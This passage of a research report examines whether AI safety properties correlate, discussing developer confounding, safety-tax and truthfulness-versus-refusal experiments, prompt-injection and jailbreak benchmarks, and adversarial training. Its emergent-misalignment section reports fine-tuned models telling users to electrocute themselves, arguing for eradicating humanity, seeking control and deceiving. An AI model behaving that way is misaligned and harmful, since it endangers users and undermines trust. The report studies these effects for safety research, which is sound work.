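If differences between developers account for shares of 0.34 and 0.57 of the variance in the two outcomes, the capability-adjusted correlation is 0.44 × (correlation between developers' averages) + 0.53 × (correlation within developers). If the developers' averages correlate perfectly and the outcomes are uncorrelated within each developer, this gives 0.44. If the averages correlate at 0.7 instead, it gives 0.31. Of the twelve adjusted correlations between safety scores and outside outcomes that Wang and colleagues report for their main panel, eleven are smaller than 0.44. The exception is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and safety under jailbreaks, which both measure compliance with harmful requests.

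The InjecAgent scores in the same audit also cluster by company. The three Meta models each resisted 31% to 35% of planted instructions, and the six OpenAI models each resisted 87% to 94%. Capability doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4o mini does worse than Llama 3.3 70B on graduate-level science questions, but it resisted 88% of the planted instructions, while Llama resisted 31%.

### A second component that follows one company

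Capability scores also reflect who developed the model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single capability index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after accounting for the main dimension. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across its reasoning settings, and filled gaps with the scores of the five most similar models. It then applied principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues also used to produce their capability score.

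The first component captured about half of the variance and weighted all the benchmarks positively. The second was much smaller and only "borderline significant" compared with random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

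The method for filling in missing scores may have sharpened this pattern. The models most similar to a Claude model will often be other Claude models, so borrowing their scores makes the family look more uniform than it is. A later check, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), used separate indexes for software and mathematics instead of a second component. It found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, including recent ones, but the mathematics gap may be closing. The mathematics indexes of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general indexes.

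Epoch AI uses the component to contrast two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Either world would produce high correlations, such as the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI considers the Claude dimension slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agents and code did not also produce exceptional performance in mathematics.

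The same contrast applies to safety properties. If the correlation were contingent, companies would train for refusal, honesty and calibration separately, and the scores would still rise together without any synergy to exploit. Because of the second component, two agent-safety tests could also stay correlated after adjusting for a single capability score, since some companies' models are better agents than that score would predict.

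### What forty related models are worth

Estimates from related models are also less precise than estimates from the same number of independent models. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures this loss of precision, where m is the number of models in each group and ρ is how strongly models in the same group resemble each other. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a design effect of 3.1 for five models that voted on whether software packages involved cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was 3.1 times what five independent voters would have produced, so the five models were equivalent to 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent ones.

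A sample might contain 40 models, five from each of eight developers. If developer accounts for 0.57 of the variation in a safety score, as with safety under jailbreaks, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.57 = 3.28. The 40 models then estimate the average score about as precisely as 12 unrelated models would. The loss of precision is smaller for a correlation between two scores, because it depends on a developer's models resembling each other on both. In that case the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where m is the number of models per developer and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of variation in the two scores that developer accounts for.

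| Share of variation between developers, first and second score | Unrelated models that would be as informative | Range chance allows when the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 |
| 0.34 and 0.57 | 23 | −0.42 to 0.42 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 11 | −0.59 to 0.59 |
| 1 and 1 | 8 | −0.70 to 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.35 would be statistically significant among 40 unrelated models, but not with the developer shares that Wang and colleagues found. In the bottom row, each developer's five models are copies of one another, so the panel effectively has only eight models. The table covers only the loss of precision because it assumes that the developers' averages on the two scores are unrelated. If careful companies do well on both, the correlation is also biased upward.

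The effective number of models in a set depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate. The panel was worth about two independent votes when they counted only whether each judgement matched the accepted answer, and between four and six and a half when they compared the diversity of its errors with that of people's errors.

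### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is developer fixed effects, which means subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores and correlating what remains. In the example with six models, this correctly gives a correlation of zero. The method requires several models from each developer, and developers with only one model drop out.

Subtracting each developer's average also makes noise more important. If 10% of a score's variance is noise and 60% lies between developers, noise makes up a quarter of the variance that remains, which pulls any remaining correlation towards zero. The subtraction can also hide a real synergy. If honesty training does make models more robust, the clearest sign may be that the companies that do the most of it have the most robust models, and fixed effects discard that comparison. Fixed effects also don't remove the effect of a filter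 that a company puts around only some of its models. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, a filter blocked everything for Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the prompts itself.

Random effects need less data than estimating each developer's baseline freely. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of knowledge tests in many languages, gives each model family its own baseline accuracy and its own rate of improvement with size, and treats these as draws from a normal distribution. It notes that without such terms, a regression treats related models as independent and produces intervals that are too narrow. But random effects assume that a family's baseline is unrelated to the predictor. In a regression of refusal on honesty, that assumption fails when careful companies' models score high on both, which is the confounding at issue. Adding each developer's average honesty as a second predictor fixes this,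 but again requires several models from each developer.

Recomputing a correlation with one developer left out at a time is easy and needs no model of how developers differ. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety is 0.02, but it rises to 0.39 without Meta's three models. All three label most harmless records unsafe, and two of them have some of the highest AgentHarm safety scores. Leaving out a different developer lowers the correlation to −0.22. This check can show that a result depends on one developer, but it cannot detect a confounder shared by all eight.

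Researchers can also resample whole developers, drawing companies with replacement and including every model from each company drawn. This usually widens the confidence interval without moving the estimate, so it does not remove the confounding. In Wang and colleagues' data, AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with safety under jailbreaks exceeds its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks by 0.59. The interval for that difference is 0.07 to 1.10 when resampling single models and 0.00 to 1.10 when resampling the eight developers. With so few developers, even the wider interval is rough. Resampling developers also assumes that companies are independent, which Kim and colleagues' results make doubtful.

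Finally, a researcher can compare successive versions from one developer, which largely controls for the company's general habits. Wang and colleagues' published scores allow three such comparisons, and in all three a higher score means a safer model.

| Earlier and later release | AgentHarm safety | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 to 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.31 |
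| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.72 to 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.31 to 0.51 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.89 to 0.87 |

AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity moved in opposite directions in the first two comparisons and together in the third. Three pairs are too few to show whether the two properties conflict. The models in each pair also differ in many ways, since a company may alter its training data, reward model and guidelines between releases. Checkpoints from a single training run differ less, so comparisons between them are easier to interpret, but few developers publish such checkpoints.

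## Post-training experiments on a single base model

Researchers without access to a company's checkpoints can make their own. They download an open model, train a copy on, for instance, examples of honest answers, and run the original and the copy through the same safety tests. Both have the same size, pretraining text and developer, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores. The researcher also knows that the honesty training came before any change in robustness. The base model here is whichever model the researcher starts from, which may already be a chat model.

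Post-training can still change a model's general capability or teach it several traits at once. A careful experiment therefore measures capability before and after training and includes another copy of the base model trained on similar data without the trait in question.

### How a trade-off in every model can look like a synergy

Suppose a researcher makes two variants of each of three base models, one trained for truthfulness and one for robustness.

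| Base model | Trained for | Truthfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Robustness | 50 | 60 |
| Small | Truthfulness | 60 | 50 |
| Medium | Robustness | 65 | 75 |
| Medium | Truthfulness | 75 | 65 |
| Large | Robustness | 80 | 90 |
| Large | Truthfulness | 90 | 80 |

In each pair of variants built on the same base model, the one that scores ten points higher on truthfulness scores ten points lower on robustness, yet across all six models the two scores correlate at +0.71. The formula for splitting a correlation into within-developer and between-developer parts also works for base models. Differences between base models account for 85.7% of the variation in each score, so the correlation is 0.857 × 1 + 0.143 × (−1), or 0.71. A developer who saw the six models' scores without knowing which models share a base model would expect truthfulness training to improve robustness, when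 it lowers robustness by ten points.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a correlation that disappears within individual models. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, in ten languages, each paired with a country. For each country, the benchmark has 450 jailbreak prompts about harms in local settings, such as forging property records to steal the lump-sum deposits that Korean tenants pay. It also has 100 everyday requests that contain a local taboo, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, which the model must notice to score. Choi and colleagues also gave each model the same 500 MMLU questions in every language, which produced 100 combinations of model and language.

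| Correlation of MMLU accuracy with | All 100 combinations | After removing model and language averages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Share of taboos noticed | +0.84 | +0.23 |

Across all combinations of model and language, fewer attacks succeed where MMLU accuracy is higher. Removing each model's and each language's average leaves little or no relationship, with an estimate of −0.03 and a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.19. For example, a model that does unusually well on MMLU in Hindi, compared with its own results in other languages and with other models in Hindi, shows little or no unusual resistance to attacks in Hindi.

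This contrast is between languages, not training variants, so it shows how differences between models can affect a correlation but not what effect any training would have. It may also understate the link within models, because MMLU accuracy varies little between languages. The ten-model average ranges only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and chance can move a single score on 500 questions by about 1.5 points. As with developer fixed effects, much of the variation that remains after the subtraction may be noise.

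The benchmark's two safety scores also show an apparent synergy, most of which comes from three models with downloadable weights. Across all ten models, those that noticed more taboos let fewer attacks through (a correlation of −0.74), but among the seven closed models the correlation is −0.27. Across countries within a single model, the sign varies by model. Grok 4.20 let fewer attacks through in countries where it noticed more taboos (−0.63), while Gemini 3.1 Pro let slightly more through (+0.33). With ten countries per model, either correlation could be due to chance.

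### Preference training and five safety properties

*More RLHF, More Trust?* changed the models instead of only comparing them. Its four models, three from the Pythia family and Llama 7B, range from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They are long out of date, but few later studies measure as many properties at once. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate the answers people had preferred in about 100,000 comparisons, from a dataset Anthropic collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model then went through preference training with either PPO, which rewards answers that a separate reward model rates highly, or DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

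| Property | Change, averaged over the models | Stage that did most |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong actions | Errors fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | All stages helped |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up 150%, from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaking private details | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
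| Toxic language | No clear change | None |

One training recipe improved one safety property, worsened three and left a fifth about the same. If general preference training made a model safer overall, all five should have improved.

Some of the divergence may come from the tests. The stereotype test asks whether the model agrees with a biased statement, and "yes" counts as bias. The ethics test describes 983 actions, all of them wrong, and asks whether each is against human morality, so "yes" is always correct. A model that learned to say "yes" more often would look both more ethical and more biased. *More RLHF, More Trust?* suggests that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, and offers a similar reason for the privacy result, where the user asks the model to reveal a detail it has promised to protect. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the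 models had become better judges or only more agreeable.

The fall in TruthfulQA accuracy is also hard to interpret. The study used the multiple-choice version, which correlates strongly with capability across finished models, so the models may have lost some ability during fine-tuning instead of becoming less truthful.

### What safety training costs in reasoning

Later experiments measure capability directly, usually on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These experiments use "safety tax" to mean lost reasoning ability, whereas Deniz and colleagues used it to mean needless refusals. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training.

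*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) followed one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through two stages of training. Training on reasoning examples had produced s1.1, which was then trained with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. The answers came from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each answer is a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before answering. The table gives average accuracy on a mathematics competition, the MATH benchmark and GPQA, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

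| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more likely to give harmful answers, and safety training reversed both changes. Huang and colleagues repeated the safety training on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring capability with GPQA. Across the Qwen model and the nine versions derived from it, GPQA accuracy and the rate of harmful answers have a correlation of 0.94, although all ten models have the same size and pretraining. Capability can therefore correlate with safety even when scale is constant, and here the correlation is negative.

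Training on DirectRefusal left s1.1 less accurate than the Qwen model it came from, so it did more than undo the reasoning training. DirectRefusal's short, fixed reasoning may have taught the model to stop reasoning early, which would lower its accuracy in mathematics whatever the subject of the training examples. Training a copy on equally short answers to harmless questions would have tested this. SafeChain's longer reasoning lowered accuracy less but also reduced harmful answers less. On LIMO, another of the models, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers (29.5% before, 30.5% after).

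How much capability a model loses in safety training, and sometimes whether it loses any, depends on the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) removed only the refusal statement from the answers used in safety training. The models then refused fewer harmless requests, showed no consistent change on six capability benchmarks, and were comparably safe on four benchmarks of jailbreak-style prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after human-feedback training, but its definition of the safety tax as something that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes is too strong. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method, which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the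 model undergoes safety training. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better balance of safety and capability, so short reasoning can't fully explain the capability loss from DirectRefusal.

### Truthfulness against refusal

Making a model more truthful can also weaken refusal. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* tested two truthfulness methods, ITI and TruthX, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both methods, which adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, raised its TruthfulQA scores but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

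The paper then varied the strength of such an adjustment. It trained a very small set of added weights, limited to a single direction of change, on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. Pushing the model's activations along this direction makes it less accurate, and reversing the push makes it more accurate. StrongREJECT, like AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests.

| Strength of push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attacks that succeed | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed |
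|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A comparison of finished models would probably have found a trade-off too, but because of differences in general capability. In Ren and colleagues' data, capability alone would produce a correlation of about −0.25 between TruthfulQA scores and resistance to human-written jailbreaks.

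The paper's explanation is that some attention heads, components that move information between words, take part in both false answers and refusals. After the push towards truth, the heads that support refusal were less active. Disabling 20 heads involved in both behaviours also made attacks much more successful. But the paper also trains models in a way that protects the directions linked to refusal, and reports that this preserves refusal. If so, the trade-off comes from methods that disturb both behaviours at once, and a model can become more truthful without refusing less.

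I would also be cautious about the accuracy figures. If they come from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has four or five options per question, guessing would score 20% to 25%. A strong push that scrambled the model's answers could raise a score of 14% to about that level. The same scrambling could disrupt refusals, so a capability test at each strength would be useful.

### Emergent misalignment

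In all of these experiments, improving one trait left others unchanged or made some of them worse. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, narrow training shifts many behaviours in the same direction. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies that produced the effect with incorrect advice, with training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and with data whose examples were harmless on their own.

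A small change to the model can induce the effect, which is evidence for a common cause inside the model. Researchers have induced it with an added set of weights limited to a single direction, like the one in the truthfulness experiment. Others have found a few directions in the model's activity that increase misbehaviour when strengthened and reduce it when weakened, and they interpret these as a misaligned persona that already existed in the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared the model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap, as expected if both come from one source. Activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned the later answers would be, so the starting model partly determines where the damage appears.

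But a single cause doesn't explain everything. Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and toxic language. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations. A common cause could raise every behaviour somewhat while the training data determines which rise most. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of the difference between profiles may be due to chance.

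The explanation is unsettled. Besides the persona account, researchers have proposed that models infer an intention from the data (someone who writes insecure code without warning probably means harm) or that the cause lies in the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each account is based on different models, data and training setups, so nobody has yet been able to test them against each other.

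The important question for synergies is whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. Emergent misalignment makes this plausible, because reversing a direction that makes many behaviours worse might make them better. Researchers could test this directly with the opposite of the original experiment. They would train a model on narrow examples of good behaviour, such as code whose author openly points out its weaknesses, and then check whether it also became less deceptive or sycophantic on unrelated subjects.

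EMERGE's control models come close to this. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers, and its rate of misbehaviour hardly changed. This confirms that the bad answers, not the fine-tuning, caused the misalignment. It is weak evidence on whether training on good answers improves behaviour more broadly, because a chat model that seldom misbehaves has little room to improve.

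There is better evidence that refusal spreads between prompts that resemble each other, even when refusing is the wrong response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how closely a model's learning on one prompt was tied to its response to another during safety training. The tie between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful was particularly strong throughout, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts also raised refusals of the harmless ones. This is a likely reason why refusal and over-refusal benchmarks load in opposite directions in factor analyses.

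Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, trained larger Pythia models on the outputs of smaller ones. Fairness and robustness carried over best when they trained both models for the property, and privacy didn't carry over. Their experiments follow each property separately from model to model, so they don't show whether fairness training also improves robustness.

Many studies of emergent misalignment checked capability poorly. Typically, a language model graded free-form answers to fewer than ten questions, or at most about fifty, against fixed cut-offs for alignment and coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that the reported misalignment rates vary greatly with the judge and the cut-offs, and that these rates don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. EMERGE uses 3,202 questions, removes those from the same subject area as the training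 data, ignores incoherent answers, and reports capability and refusal alongside misbehaviour.

These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. One of the eight behaviours is hallucination, which EMERGE scores against a reference answer. A model that has become less knowledgeable can give a coherent but false answer, and the benchmark would count this as misaligned. The matched controls don't rule this out when the harmful dataset consists of incorrect advice, because only the misaligned copy learns the wrong facts. Increases in toxic language or hostility to humans are therefore more convincing evidence of misalignment than an increase in hallucination, since ignorance is unlikely to explain toxicity or hostility.

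### When fine-tuning damages the model being measured

Fine-tuning on harmless data can distort safety scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and used Meta's Llama Guard classifier to label the replies. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at its most accurate checkpoint were as follows.

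| Fine-tuned on | Form of the answers | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Harmful replies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Worked solution | 57.7% to 72.8% | 27.0% to 8.5% |
| Science10k (science questions) | Explanation and a letter | 29.5% to 75.3% | 27.0% to 14.2% |
| ARC (school science) | One letter | 78.2% to 86.9% | 27.0% to 48.7% |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | True or false | 87.2% to 90.1% | 27.0% to 5.2% |

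The ARC result shows a large apparent loss of safety, which was worse for the larger Qwen model, whose rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that models trained on one-letter answers had begun to answer the safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime gives no help. The classifier had probably seen nothing like them in its own training. The safety score therefore counted the loss of the ability to write a normal answer as harm.

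A researcher who trains a model on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, to make it more truthful, might find that its harmful replies nearly double. The answer format could account for the whole increase, but she could easily mistake it for a trade-off between truthfulness and safety. A judge that counted any useless reply as safe would lead to the opposite mistake, as harm-only scores did with the weak phone agents. Choi and colleagues found something similar among 27 models built for particular countries. Only 8.0% of attacks succeeded against CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent and only 29.1% were proper refusals.

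Accuracy on ARC, the fine-tuning task, rose while the model's ordinary writing broke down, so it did not reveal the problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model (here the much older GPT-2) assigns low probability to a text. Perplexity and the apparent rate of harm tended to rise together. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score, and suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format the model was trained on.

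Even when the replies are coherent, the choice of test can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After fine-tuning on the maths dataset GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave far fewer harmful replies than before to the unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, but more to another set of harmful requests, BeaverTails-Intent.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, which corrects the fine-tuned weights to keep them closer to the model's original safety training. Its effects varied with the model and the data. On the Llama models, it usually reduced harmful replies but also lowered accuracy somewhat, as the safety-tax studies would suggest. On the smaller Qwen model trained on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 72.8% to 78.1% and reduced harmful replies from 8.5% to 6.6%. On the larger Qwen model trained on Science10k, it lowered accuracy and increased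 harmful replies.

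## Adversarial training at fixed model size

Post-training experiments on language models keep the size fixed but change much else, because the added examples introduce new subjects, formats and tones. Adversarial training of image classifiers changes less. A researcher trains the same network twice on the same labeled pictures, but in one run alters each picture slightly before the network learns from it. If the network trained on altered pictures is also better calibrated or easier to interpret, neither its size nor the subject of its data can explain the difference. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are tiny by today's standards, so they are now useful mainly for how they separate one property from another.

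### Learning from the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each picture:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and E the average over the training data. δ is a small change to the picture, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum and the outer minimum alternate:

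1. For each picture in a batch, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that raises it fastest.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures, keeping the original labels.
3. Search again from scratch for the next batch, because the old changes no longer suit the new weights.

Under one common limit, the attacker can change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. Another limits the total size of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

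Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack, so a weak attack can make it look too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that tests every defence with the same strong set of attacks. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. The standard attacks reduced it to 18.5%, and restarting one of them 30 times from different random points reduced it to 7.4%. A study looking for a synergy between that network's robustness and its calibration would have been misleading, because the network had little robustness.

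### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one small residual network on CIFAR-10 with attacks of increasing strength.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under an attack of that strength | Standard network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | | |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
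| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing unaltered pictures into every batch recovered some of the lost ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.56%.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the drop in standard accuracy with an invented task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves that mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side,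 and a classifier that uses the average is then right 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1.

Every classifier faces this tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy on the task. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error rate. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is 95% accurate both on ordinary data and under attack.

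More data doesn't help in the invented task, since the conflict lies in the features themselves, but Croce and colleagues found that extra training images reduce the trade-off with real pictures. The best network on their CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.58% accuracy under attack. Every highly robust network there still had noticeably lower ordinary accuracy than standard ones. When data is very scarce, adversarial training can instead raise ordinary accuracy, as it did on small samples of handwritten digits, because the altered pictures worked as additional examples.

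Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the conflict more broadly. Any correlation that predicts the label helps accuracy on a fixed dataset, but only correlations that survive a change of conditions help robustness. They argue that restricting a model to stable causal features could reduce the conflict. The invented task fits their description, although its attacker moves thousands of inputs by tiny amounts, while they mostly have in mind changes of population or measurement.

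The fall in accuracy makes the side effects of adversarial training harder to identify. Two networks of the same size can differ by 12 points in ordinary accuracy, so matching their size doesn't match their capability. Researchers can match accuracy by comparing the robust network with a smaller or less trained standard one, but then the networks differ in size or amount of training. They can also give the robust network extra data, but then the training data differ. Each side effect therefore needs a separate check against ordinary accuracy.

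### Gradients that people can read

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input measures how much each pixel affects the network's answer. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients as images. For standard networks the gradients looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and outlines. The researchers also attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. The attacks on robust networks produced images that resembled another class, such as a different animal, while those on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original.

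*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes related findings by Engstrom and colleagues, who could approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features alone, but not from a standard network's. They suggest that training a network to ignore changes that people also ignore makes its features more like the ones people use.

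Lower accuracy is unlikely to be the cause of the clearer gradients. The digit-recognition networks whose gradients Tsipras and colleagues plotted lost less than two points of accuracy to adversarial training, and their gradients became clearer too. Recalibration should also matter little, since rescaling a network's confidence mostly changes the size of the gradients and largely preserves the pattern of important pixels. The weakness of this evidence is that it relies on the researchers' own judgment that their pictures look better, and Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments exploratory.

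The benefit may also be limited to photographs. Cresswell notes that in other kinds of data, the features that withstand attack don't match patterns people can perceive, and adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful to what the model does.

### Better features for other tasks

Salman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, then reused them for 12 other image tasks, such as identifying aircraft, birds or food. When they froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its features, the best adversarially trained networks averaged 73.6% accuracy over the 12 tasks and the best standard ones 68.5%. Most of the gap comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the adversarially trained networks led by 14 and 21 points. On the other ten tasks their average lead was 2.7 points. When the whole network was retrained for each task,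 the overall lead shrank to 0.8 points (87.3% against 86.6%).

The comparison also holds up when checked for size and accuracy. Salman and colleagues trained several architectures both ways, keeping the robustness level constant. This report uses their labels, C, D and F, for the three architectures with published figures for both versions.

| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy, standard and robust | CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer, standard and robust |
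|---|---|---|
| C | 73.66% and 56.78% | 96.08% and 97.27% |
| D | 65.26% and 50.05% | 95.86% and 96.91% |
| F | 60.97% and 41.03% | 95.55% and 95.99% |

At the same size, the robust network was 15 to 20 points less accurate on ImageNet and still transferred slightly better. Among networks trained the same way, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better transfer, so lower accuracy put the robust networks at a disadvantage. A robust network with architecture A reached 66.12% on ImageNet, close to the standard network with architecture D, and beat it on CIFAR-10 by 98.67% to 95.86%, though the two differ in architecture. Recalibration hardly applies here, because transferring to a new task involves training a new output layer.

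Some of the advantage depends on choosing the right amount of robustness. Salman and colleagues picked the best training strength for each task, using separate runs for choosing it and reporting the result. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 favoured strong adversarial training, but the other ten tasks favoured perturbation limits about a tenth as large. When the researchers first shrank every dataset's pictures to the size of CIFAR-10's, the tasks responded much more alike. Ignoring fine detail apparently hurts least on low-resolution pictures, where that detail is already gone.

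The side effect also depends on network size. Widening standard networks eventually stopped improving transfer and sometimes harmed it, while robust networks kept improving over the widths tested. An experiment at one fixed size therefore measures the side effect only at that size, and it could be larger or smaller in a bigger network.

### Lower confidence and the calibration dispute

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compares each of 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with a standard network of the same architecture. The robust networks were consistently less confident, especially in their wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, their mean calibration error was 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the standard networks, which looks like a clear synergy between robustness and calibration.

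Croce and colleagues found the reverse on networks from the same leaderboard. Their standard network had an expected calibration error of 4%, while the robust ones averaged 21% and one reached 70%. Most of the robust networks were underconfident.

The 0.67 can't be an ordinary expected calibration error. Most of the standard networks are right about 95% of the time, so an average gap of 0.67 between confidence and accuracy would require an average confidence below 40%. But Grabinski and colleagues describe these networks as highly confident. Their general formula includes a version that measures the worst-calibrated group of answers instead of the average, which might explain the 0.67. Croce and colleagues' 4% is much easier to reconcile with 95% accuracy.

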